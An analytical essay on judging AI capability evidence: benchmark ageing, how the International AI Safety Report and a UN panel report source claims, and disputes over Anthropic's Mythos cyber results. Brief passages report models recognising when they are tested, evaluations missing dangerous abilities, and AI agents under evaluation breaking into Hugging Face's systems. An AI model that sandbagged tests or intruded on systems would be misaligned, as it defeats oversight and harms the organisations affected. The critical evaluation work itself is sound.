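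The Nature version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), shows how peer review adds to the delay. The journal received it in May 2025 and published it in January 2026. In the meantime, the researchers added newer models, the best of which, GPT-5, scored 25.3%. But the abstract still said that leading models "demonstrate low accuracy", and other writers continued to repeat the early results. In February 2026, *ReThinker* (2026) said most models score below 10% on the exam. In July, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) put leading models at about 20 to 40%, although Claude Mythos Preview had already scored well above that.

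The press had the same problem. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*, an article about the Nature paper, states in its headline that AI is "currently failing" the exam. It lists scores of 2.7% to 8% before mentioning, further down, that newer models had reached 40% to 50%.

### The Remote Labor Index

Scores on paid work have changed even faster. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly as freelancers, including animations, building designs and data analyses. The typical project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

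In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In its November 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mazeika and colleagues use 230 private projects for scoring, so a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is a rise from about six successes to 95. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain it, because the projects are private.

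The paper's description of AI agents as "near the floor" was accurate when it came out but badly out of date 13 months later. Its evidence about the grading has aged too. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but nearly all the work was unacceptable, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The figure therefore gives little assurance that evaluators agree today, when agents produce far more acceptable work.

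### Which claims age fastest

Claims about what models cannot do go out of date fastest, because a single success by a new model can refute them. Scores and rankings also date quickly. At least five models held the top place on Epoch's index in 2026. Evidence that a model can do something lasts longer, since newer models usually keep the abilities of older ones, although a developer may train a later model to refuse the task.

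Findings about how models fail tend to stay valid longer than measurements of how often they fail. Phan and colleagues compared models' stated confidence in their answers to Humanity's Last Exam with their accuracy. The calibration error was 89% for GPT-4o and, in the Nature version of the paper, 50% for GPT-5. Still quoting 89% at that point would have exaggerated the problem, but models could still be confidently wrong.

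Problems with evaluation methods may last longest. A wrong answer key stays wrong even as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed checklists were a poor way to grade creative work, because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. That finding still applies to better models, and it may matter more as their work improves and its faults become harder to spot.

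A rater can use a study from 2024 to decide what to test for, but should not use it to say how current models perform. For any claim about performance, the rater needs to know which model was tested and when, since the results can be published many months later.

### The case for older evidence

An important advantage of older evidence is that outsiders have had time to produce and check it. The highest scores on both Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index come from an announcement by the company that makes the model, so a careful rater might prefer an independent result from the previous year.

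Independent tests of new models can also be hard to run. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that after Anthropic released the model, the predecessor of Claude Fable 5.2, it refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and its rankings depended on how testers treated refusals. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, declined to run its usual verified tests because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed its private questions.

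These are good reasons to treat a new score as provisional, but they don't justify treating an old score as current. An independent test of last year's model is almost no evidence of whether a developer's claim about this year's model is true. When only the developer has tested the latest model, a rater can report that score as the developer's claim and give the latest independent result beside it, with both dates.

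Better evidence doesn't have to be this old, either. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that, among medical studies of model families that developers were still updating, randomised trials used models no older than other studies did. They attribute the difference in age to the choice of model rather than the time that research takes. Cost is one likely reason for that choice. Gringras and Salahshoor note that a leading reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per word as a cheaper one from the same company. Researchers who can't afford to run a whole study on the best model could repeat a small part of it on a current one shortly before publication.

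## How the International AI Safety Report is made and how to check its claims

The International AI Safety Report is an evidence synthesis written mostly in prose, unlike the Stanford AI Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which consist mostly of numbers. It can help a rater judge how real a risk is, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks, as well as how models score. But the summaries at the front are several steps removed from the underlying studies, and at least one prominent claim changed between the study and the summary.

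### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, wrote that month that the summit had generated support for an international panel of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The British government commissioned the report, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to the PR Newswire press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

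The first edition came out in January 2025. It drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. The report covered environmental damage, copyright and privacy as well as weapons and cyberattacks. AI then changed so quickly that the team published two interim updates before the second edition.

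*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. It has a narrower scope than before, focusing on what the team calls "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer covers bias, environmental damage, privacy or copyright, partly because a United Nations panel is to cover a wider range of subjects. The absence of copyright from the 2026 edition is therefore not evidence that the experts stopped worrying about it.

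### Who writes it and who decides

The report's recommended citation lists 93 people. Of these, 34, including Bengio, were on the writing team. The others are senior advisers, two advisers to Bengio, and the 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel. Descriptions of the report usually mention "over 100 experts", and the press release says that they wrote it, but most of them only advised or commented.

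The United Nations, the OECD, the European Union and 29 countries each nominated one member of the panel. Australia's nominee, for example, was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). People often shorten "more than 30 countries and international organisations" to "30 countries", which overstates the number of countries by one. The panel gave only technical feedback, so nominating a member did not mean that a government approved the text.

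Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers had full discretion over the content and adopted comments "where appropriate". Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the content. The report opens with forewords by a British and an Indian minister but makes no policy recommendations itself. In his foreword, the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls fair access to computing power and data essential, which is his own position and not a finding of the report.

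The United States is missing from the list of countries. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the American government had declined to back the second edition, although it had commented on earlier drafts and the first edition had named its Department of Commerce. It is unclear whether officials objected to the content or were withdrawing from international agreements, as they did in other fields that January. Their decision probably has little effect on the science, because researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT helped write or advise on the report and the largest American AI companies reviewed it. It does more to reduce the report's diplomatic weight, because most leading developers are American.

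Organisers of a report like this must trade off rigour, speed and inclusion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has governments approve its summaries line by line. This makes the summaries hard for governments to disown later, but it takes a long time and lets every delegation try to soften the wording. Bengio's team took in evidence until December 2025 and published in February 2026. That is very fast for a document with more than 30 official nominees, and it was possible partly because the team did not ask the nominees' governments to agree.

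### Which sources the writers admit

The International AI Safety Report cites almost every kind of source, including journal articles, preprints, government threat assessments, think-tank reports, system cards and even product pages. It doesn't rank these by quality or mark preprints in the text, so readers have to look up a citation's number in the reference list to learn whether the source is a preprint.

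In the report, an asterisk after a reference number means that a for-profit AI company published the source or more than half of its authors work for such companies. The asterisk signals a possible conflict of interest, but the source may still be correct. A paper with exactly half its authors at such companies has no asterisk, no matter how much of the work those companies funded.

The team did not apply this rule consistently. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current models, came almost entirely from Google researchers but has no asterisk. DeepMind's 2021 paper on predicting the shapes of proteins and OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback have none either, though a 2022 Anthropic paper similar to OpenAI's does. All three unmarked papers appeared in a journal or in conference proceedings, while the Anthropic paper is a preprint,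 so someone may have exempted peer-reviewed papers, although the stated rule has no such exception. An asterisk is therefore good evidence of a company source, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of independence.

The asterisks still help readers see what a finding rests on. A table in the cyberattacks chapter shows whether AI contributed to recent trends in phishing, influence campaigns, data theft and attack development. It cites 14 sources, 11 of them marked with asterisks. Most come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, such as CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Check Point. These companies see far more attacks than any university, which is a good reason to cite them, but they also benefit when customers are worried. Bengio's team warns that reports of this kind rarely let anyone confidently attribute a trend to AI.

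The Safety Report shares people and data with other publications in this field. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, belongs to the report's writing group, and the report's main chart of benchmark scores uses Epoch's data. Raymond Perrault, who helps lead the AI Index's steering committee, was an informal reviewer. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people know this research well. But a rater who finds the same trend in the AI Index, Epoch's data and the Safety Report may be counting one piece of evidence three times.

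### How the writers express doubt and disagreement

The International AI Safety Report mostly expresses confidence in words. Its table on cyberattacks describes AI as "very likely" to have contributed to one trend and "likely" to have contributed to another. The report gives reasons for these judgements, for example that the task is clearly within AI's abilities and that several sources report real cases, but no probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. Without such a definition, readers can accept the same judgement while assuming quite different probabilities.

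The meaning of a summary claim can depend heavily on details given later in the report. For example, the key developments at the front of the report include the claim that AI agents can now "reliably complete" some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. "Reliably" here means in 80% of attempts, which the report later says is probably too low for many professional uses without supervision.

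The report gives numerical forecasts where they exist and shows where forecasters disagree. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. For the years to 2030, the report presents four OECD scenarios, from a standstill to AI that matches people at most mental work. It describes all four as plausible and says experts largely disagree about which is most likely. Quoting only the fastest or slowest scenario would therefore imply a choice that the report does not make.

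One table in the report lists what "most experts agree" AI can and can't do, without citing a survey. According to the table, AI in late 2025 could not carry out projects lasting several days or solve mathematical problems that need new insight. Eleven months later, the best agent succeeded on about two in five of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, and the entry on mathematics no longer holds either.

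### The evidence dilemma

The central idea of the International AI Safety Report is the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Research on biological weapons shows how the dilemma arises. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Researchers cannot ethically or legally ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Early uplift studies by RAND and OpenAI found little or no effect, but they were small, their participants may not have been typical, and the models they tested were soon out of date. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its newer models, with the relevant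 safeguards removed, gave substantial help compared with the internet alone, though this result came from the models' own developer. An industry group had paid for a further study, but its results were not available when the Safety Report closed to new evidence.

In 2025 several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, added safeguards to new models without waiting for proof of danger, because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Whether that is sensible depends on how well the safeguards work and what drawbacks they have.

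To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a harm would cost society 100 units and a rule against it costs 2. If the rule halves the chance of the harm, it is worth having whenever the original chance is above 4%, since half of 4% of 100 is 2. If the rule reduces the chance by only a tenth, the original chance has to be above 20%. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for cheap measures that probably work than for expensive ones that nobody has tested. For biological weapons, Bengio's team doesn't estimate the chance of harm or how much safeguards reduce it, and notes that many safeguards have had little thorough testing. Readers have to supply their own numbers, which is largely why they can accept all the evidence in the report and still disagree about policy.

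The dilemma is also limited as an argument, because it applies to almost any new technology and doesn't by itself favour acting or waiting. Officials who have already decided whether to regulate will stress whichever risk supports their decision, either the harm from delay or the harm from a bad rule. The dilemma is useful because it forces officials on both sides to say what evidence would change their minds.

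### What tests before release can miss

Some of the evidence arrives slowly because tests are a poor substitute for experience. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release test results to reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be after release. A model can prove more or less useful or dangerous than its test results indicated.

Tests often make models look more useful than they are. Leading models can pass medical exams, yet in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. In another study, an agent wrote working code that needed a lot of human effort before it could be used in a real project. In a third, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, though they believed it was speeding them up.

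For dangerous abilities, the more worrying error is a test that makes a dangerous model look harmless. Testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, and outsiders have reportedly got stronger hacking performance out of some models than pre-release tests found. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. No finite set of tests can prove that a model can't do something, because a different prompt might succeed. A tester's failure to elicit a dangerous ability is weak evidence of safety unless the tester tried hard.

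A result can also depend on the choice of test. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Both results are true, and a rater could use either to support almost any grade for hacking ability.

Similar care is necessary with one of the report's most striking results, that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. The result comes from a question-and-answer benchmark. Good advice about a failed experiment is useful, and the writers reasonably treat it as practical knowledge that used to come only from laboratory work. But neither the model nor a novice following its advice carried out the experiments. Inferring laboratory performance from benchmark answers is, in Kane's terms, an extrapolation, and the uplift studies are an attempt to test it.

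### Tracing a claim: biological tools with high misuse potential

The executive summary and the key information boxes have no reference numbers. To check a claim from either, a reader has to find the matching passage in the body and look up its reference number in the reference list.

According to the section on biological weapons, one study found that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of the high-risk tools were fully open source. Biological AI tools are specialised programs for tasks such as designing proteins. The reference is to the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe.

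This source is itself a rating that combines judgments of how dangerous each tool's abilities were and how easily people could get the tool. Because the 23% depends on the source's criteria, raters shouldn't cite it as a count of actual misuse.

The percentages probably come from a small number of tools. The simplest fraction that gives 61.5% is 8 out of 13, and 13 is 23% of 56 or 57. If those are the real counts, reclassifying one tool would change the 23% by nearly two points. The 23% is also a share of the "highest-performing" tools, not of all tools. In the same passage, a separate Epoch AI survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

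The Safety Report's citation of the index is not an independent endorsement. Richard Moulange, who co-wrote the index, is also in the Safety Report's writing group, and both organisations behind the index were among the Safety Report's reviewers. This overlap is no sign of misconduct, since a report on this subject needs people who have studied it. The index has no asterisk because neither organisation is a company.

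### Tracing a claim: an AI agent among the top hackers

The second claim holds up much less well. According to the box at the start of the section on cyberattacks, an AI agent "identified 77% of vulnerabilities in real software" in a leading competition, which placed it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The executive summary repeats the 77%. The body text attributes the figure to "one AI system" in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, and cites the organiser's announcement of the results and a technical paper about one competitor's system.

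DARPA, a research agency of the American military, organised the competition. It announced that the competitors' systems together found 54 different flaws that the organisers had planted. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that there were 70 planted flaws, so the systems found 77% of them, and that seven teams took part in the final. Axios also gives 77% as the finalists' combined result. A single agent would have reached 77% only if it had found every planted flaw that any of the seven teams found, and none of these accounts suggests that one did.

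The flaws were also less "real" than the box implies, because the organisers had inserted them into real open-source programs. The body of the Safety Report states this, but the box and the summary leave it out. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which is arguably the more impressive result. That result can't be given as a percentage because nobody knows how many such flaws there were.

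The placing among 400 teams can't come from this competition. Only 42 teams reached the semifinals, and they competed by building AI systems, so there was no large field of human hackers to beat. Most likely, someone merged the results of two contests while shortening the text. An AI agent may well have finished in the top 5% of some other contest, but the source cited for the 77% does not support that claim.

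The corrected claim is that in 2025, seven teams' AI systems together found 77% of the flaws planted in real software and repaired 61% of them. This still supports the general conclusion that AI had become good at finding software flaws. But it is no longer evidence of how a single AI agent compares with people, which a rater would most want to know. DARPA had an interest in presenting its own competition as a success, but the count is probably sound because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted.

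### Tracing a claim: 700 million weekly users

The International AI Safety Report says near the front that at least 700 million people now use leading AI systems every week. The matching passage in the body covers only OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year before. The reference has an asterisk, and the number must ultimately come from OpenAI, since nobody else can count ChatGPT's users.

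The International AI Safety Report's wording differs from its source's but is defensible, because if 700 million people use ChatGPT, at least that many use leading AI systems. However, the wording omits that the figure is one company's count of its own customers. Some people may also be counted twice, since companies can count accounts more easily than people and someone may have separate accounts for home and work. Elsewhere, the International AI Safety Report says that "almost a billion" people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, but gives no reference.

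The figure was already old when the report came out. OpenAI claimed more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT in October 2025, before the evidence cut-off, and 1.2 billion for its products in September 2026. The original sentence is still true because it gives a minimum, but the figure can't be used to estimate how many people use AI now.

### Whether the report is a scientific consensus

Commentators often treat the report as a statement experts have agreed to. In a Taipei Times (2025) commentary, Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described the first edition as "signed by more than 150 experts". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, credits the summits with building consensus on the risks through the panel behind the report.

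The disclaimer in the 2026 edition makes a weaker claim. It says the report does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any individual writer or adviser, or any of the governments that supported it. The introduction says the contributors differ on some points but all believe that open scientific discussion of AI is necessary, which people on opposite sides of almost every dispute about AI could accept.

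The biological weapons section shows the disagreement inside the writing group. The writers cite a 2025 paper, whose authors include Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, for the view that practical obstacles still make it very hard for a novice to build these weapons. They also cite a 2024 paper that Moulange helped to write for the view that AI makes the work somewhat easier than the internet alone does. All four are members of the writing group. The section presents both views and leaves the question open.

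The agreement behind the report is mainly that its text describes the evidence fairly. If people who disagree about how dangerous AI is accept the same description of what the studies found, a rater can rely on that description more than on either side's own summary. The report also notes "a high degree of convergence" on its core findings. This seems right for some of them, such as the finding that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks, which is supported by evidence from many sources. But according to the same section, it remains uncertain whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall. A headline that "scientists agree AI is increasing cyberattacks" would therefore present an uncertain claim as an agreed finding.

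### Too alarmed or too cautious

Bengio, who chairs the report, and Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, have both warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them, has called such concerns "complete B.S." A sceptic could suspect that the British government settled the report's conclusions when it chose Bengio as chair.

The text gives this suspicion only limited support. Bengio worries most about AI systems escaping human control, but the International AI Safety Report states that current systems lack the necessary abilities, though they are improving in relevant areas. Two Princeton researchers well known for doubting dramatic predictions about AI also took part, Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser. The report's choice of subject is more open to criticism than its treatment of that subject. A report about emerging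 risks will spend many pages on harms that may never happen, and readers can easily take the number of pages as a measure of danger. The report warns that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that it calls for action.

Tegmark makes the opposite complaint, though he aims it at governments. In the Taipei Times commentary, he says that the Paris summit of February 2025 should at least have addressed the security concerns the first edition had raised a month earlier. The report itself lists dangers but makes no recommendations, probably because making them would have driven away some of its contributors, and perhaps some of its governments. Readers who share Tegmark's frustration may therefore doubt that it is useful. Outside the report, Bengio advises preparing for all the plausible scenarios. That is hard to turn into a budget, because a government that prepares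 for both a standstill and AI as capable as people has to decide how much to spend on each.

### Using the report in a rating

The report is most useful for deciding what a rating should cover and how strict it should be. A rater writing cybersecurity criteria can learn from it that attackers use AI, that AI is particularly good at finding software flaws, and that tests can understate a model's abilities. These findings would justify asking companies how hard they tried to bring out a model's abilities before they declared it safe. The evidence on loss of control is thinner, so it would justify asking whether a company looks for early signs, but not treating the danger as established.

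The International AI Safety Report contains almost nothing that would support a score for a particular model or company. It mentions models as examples, which weren't chosen to allow comparison. A box on biological risks describes the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it doesn't identify the strictest or cover whether the companies follow them. A company missing from the box may have a better policy or none. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025. A rater can use that figure to show that the practice is spreading, but would have to read the policies themselves to grade them.

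## The United Nations panel and the dispute over company sources

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs a newer United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The other co-chair is the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly created the panel by a resolution of 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, so having two Americans on the panel does not mean that the United States supports its findings.

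The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is charged with summarising research on AI every year without recommending policies, and its mandate excludes military uses. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, about four months after its first meeting and five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. The report is an evidence synthesis, like Bengio's other report, but the panel describes no outside review of the draft and leaves consultation with external experts for later. The reference list has 386 entries but fewer sources, because some appear twice, such as the International AI Safety Report 2026 at numbers 10 and 21.

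In September the panel added its first thematic brief, a shorter assessment of one subject. According to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief examines how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, and discusses this one real incident alongside wider research on controlling AI.

### The box on dangerous cyber capabilities

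The dispute is about a two-page box in the panel's preliminary report. The box covers AI models that find security flaws in software, and much of it concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The panel makes five specific claims in the box.

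| Claim | Reference in the box |
|---|---|
| A model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security | None |
| It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program | None |
| A model turned publicly known flaws in Linux into reliable attacks | None |
| Fixes for security bugs in the Firefox browser rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026 | A blog post by Mozilla, which makes Firefox |
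| New models recreated 83.1% of the known flaws in CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, against 66.6% for the previous generation | None |

Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, criticized the box while delegates were still meeting in Geneva, in a post on the blog flyingpenguin titled *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*. Ottenheimer writes that the box relies entirely on two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, a partner in Glasswing. The panel itself had warned against this kind of evidence, writing on page 15 that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that without independent assessment "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill".

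Ottenheimer is right about the main point but wrong about some details. The box cites Anthropic's Glasswing announcement and the Mozilla post, but not the other Anthropic page, a technical report that the panel uses elsewhere. The third reference in the box, an update to the International AI Safety Report, supports a remark about biological threats. Ottenheimer also says that the panel's evidence stops at 7 April, but the Mozilla post dates from May.

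The missing references are a more serious problem than the ones Ottenheimer lists. Three of the four claims without a reference match examples in Anthropic's announcement, so they almost certainly came from the company, and the CyberGym scores probably did too. A reader of the box can't tell, because the panel attributes the discoveries to "a model" or "a frontier model" and never states that Anthropic reported them.

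The panel's one claim with a reference, that Firefox fixes surged by 1,000%, understates the increase. Monthly fixes rose from 20–30 to 423, an increase of roughly 1,300% to 2,000%, while a 1,000% increase would have meant 220 to 330 fixes. The panel also treats the number of fixes as a rate of discovery, although the number also depends on how hard people looked and how many engineers were available to fix bugs.

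Elsewhere in the report, the panel writes that "AI developers" reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. It cites a blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, so the figure presumably describes Google alone. Citing Google would have been reasonable if the panel had named the company.

Even the warning on page 15 is less independent than it looks, because its reference is the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues.

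### What AISLE reproduced

Ottenheimer's second complaint is that the panel left out contrary evidence from AISLE, a security company. In April 2026 AISLE tested whether small, cheap models could find the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. According to Ottenheimer, the results show that the panel was wrong to use the OpenBSD flaw as evidence of what only the most advanced models can do.

AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes the tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE gave the models the function (a short, named block of code) that contained the flaw, so they did not have to search a program for it. AISLE also explained what the function was for and often added a hint, such as advice to consider what happens when a number wraps around. In the main tests, each model answered in a single reply and could not use tools or run the code.

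All eight models found a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. FreeBSD copied data from the network into a space with only about 96 bytes left, without checking that the data would fit, so an attacker could overwrite nearby memory and take over the machine. This is AISLE's most striking result, but it doesn't bear directly on the panel's box, which doesn't mention the flaw.

The OpenBSD flaw, described in the box, is much harder to spot. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its method of comparing positions in the data fails when they are about two billion apart, so one position can seem to be both before and after another. An attacker who reports such a position can crash the machine by making OpenBSD delete every gap on its list and then try to attach a new one to an entry that no longer exists.

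Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, identified this whole sequence. Kimi K2 identified part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, described the OpenBSD code as "robust".

After AISLE published these results, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. When AISLE tested this properly, the models found the real flaw every time, but in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code they reported a flaw that was no longer there. False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, and a model catches all ten but also flags 5% of the others. Its users get about 510 reports, about 500 of them false. Fort replies that a good system around the model would filter these out. That may be true, but AISLE's test did not include such a system.

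Semgrep, a second security company, made the task harder in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by giving five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and asking them to find the vulnerability. In 80 attempts across the two flaws, the models named the right function as their main finding only three times. They did much better when given only the function, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each recognising the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts.

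Most of the difference between the two companies' results therefore seems to come from how much code the models had to search and how much help they had. Semgrep says that AISLE's prompts described how the particular flaws worked, which would be more help than the "contextual hints" Fort himself describes. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also says that the models had very detailed context. AISLE published its transcripts, so readers can check how much help the models were given.

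Neither company ran Mythos under the same conditions as the other models. Anthropic let Mythos test its guesses by running the code, while Semgrep used a simple prompt. The two experiments therefore can't show how far ahead Mythos was. A fair comparison would give every model the same programs, tools and budget, and it would need Anthropic's cooperation.

AISLE's work supports a narrower conclusion than Ottenheimer's. It suggests that cheap models can explain much of what is wrong with a piece of code once someone has found the right code to examine. Fort accepts that results of the kind Anthropic describes are real and says AISLE is not claiming that Mythos lacks ability. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* adds that AISLE and a second group of sceptics left open whether Mythos is better at building working attacks.

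The panel should still have mentioned AISLE's results. The panel's mandate is to record scientific disagreement as well as agreement, and the results had been public for more than two months when the report came out. They cast doubt on what the panel writes in the box about advanced capabilities concentrating in "a sophisticated tier of the technology sector", though no one disputes that the OpenBSD flaw exists.

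### The case for citing developers

Anthropic's critics have interests too. AISLE runs a system that competes with Anthropic's and has promoted it under the title *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. Fort's conclusion that the system matters more than the model also gives customers a good reason to buy AISLE's system. Semgrep found that models do better when other software first picks out suspicious code, and admits this result was "not unwelcome". Ottenheimer complains that the panel did not cite Ottenheimer's earlier work, and offers readers a paper on Mythos to download.

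Almost every source on this subject has an interest in it, so judging sources by how much a reader has to take on trust is more useful than excluding those with an interest. AISLE published its transcripts, Semgrep published a score for every attempt, and most of the models they tested are available to anyone, so a reader who doubts either company can repeat its test.

Ottenheimer wants the panel to adopt a rule that no capability claim may enter a UN assessment on a vendor's word alone. In spring 2026, few people outside Anthropic and its partners could use Mythos. Under a strict version of the rule, the panel would have had to leave out much of the box, and its report to governments on AI and security would have barely covered the year's most discussed development.

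The panel's treatment of Humanity's Last Exam shows a possible drawback of leaving out developers' claims. The panel gives the top score as 45%, citing a leaderboard run by Scale AI. That figure is more independent than Anthropic's own result for Claude Mythos Preview without tools, but almost 12 points lower.

Some of Anthropic's claims also require less trust than others. OpenBSD's developers repaired the flaw in their open-source code, which is strong evidence that it was real. But only people who saw the run know how much help the model had, so outsiders can't confirm that it found the flaw "autonomously". They also can't count unpublished flaws, so they have to take Anthropic's total of thousands largely on trust. In the box, the panel reports the discovery and the autonomy with equal confidence.

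### Doubling every four to seven months

The panel writes in its executive summary that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, according to "one study". The summary has no reference numbers, but a chart later in the report shows the same trend. The panel adapted the chart from Epoch AI, which used time horizons measured by METR. METR does not sell models, so the panel is not relying on a developer's account of its own product here.

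The "length" of a task is the time skilled people need to do it. The panel's note to the chart uses the word "complexity", which is not the same thing, since two hours of routine corrections may need less skill than twenty minutes spent on a subtle fault.

The range "four to seven months" combines two rates that the chart shows for successive periods. The time horizon doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months after that. A single range hides this acceleration. It looks like a margin of error, and it suggests that the older, slower rate is as good a guide to the present as the newer one.

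The range is wide, since a time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3 times. The panel adds that if the trend continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Going from eight-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks would take about 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at the fast end of the range and 16 months at the slow end. Even then, a model would fail about half of the 40-hour tasks, because METR sets time horizons at a 50% success rate.

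### Credibility, legitimacy and languages

Three weeks before the preliminary report came out, Tony Oweke argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a scientific body advising governments needs both credibility and legitimacy. Credibility comes from rigorous methods and freedom from political pressure. Governments grant legitimacy when they feel that a body responds to their priorities and represents countries like theirs. Too much government involvement damages the science, but without any, the findings may be irrelevant to policymakers.

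Governments help choose the questions for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and each cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year and can publish thematic briefs in between, with less scrutiny. Oweke previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have some say in how the panel works. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it.

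Both sides agreed that technology companies should not influence the panel. Oweke doubts that it can avoid this, since four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. But a panel without any company employees would have faced the same choice over Mythos, because the evidence would still have come from a company. The panel's lack of rules probably matters more than its membership. The governments on the climate panel set its rules on conflicts of interest and the preparation of reports. For the AI panel, governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution that leaves open how to settle the panel's working methods. The panel could presumably adopt a rule on company sources itself.

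Ottenheimer's complaint about languages concerns legitimacy. It was accurate when the report came out in July, because the panel's web page, *Preliminary Report*, had the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. Translations can follow, so anyone repeating the complaint would need to check the page first.

Ottenheimer also says that ministries reading in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish received Anthropic's claims without their context, but the summary does not mention Mythos or any of the five claims in the box. Those readers did get the task-doubling claim, but not the chart that explains it, the references, or the list of questions on which the panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

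### Testing a company's claim

A rater can rarely avoid company sources, but can ask four questions about each claim: who measured it, who could check it, who has tried to check it, and how the rating would change without it. The table applies these questions to claims from the preliminary report.

| Claim | Who measured it | Who could check it | Who has tried | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
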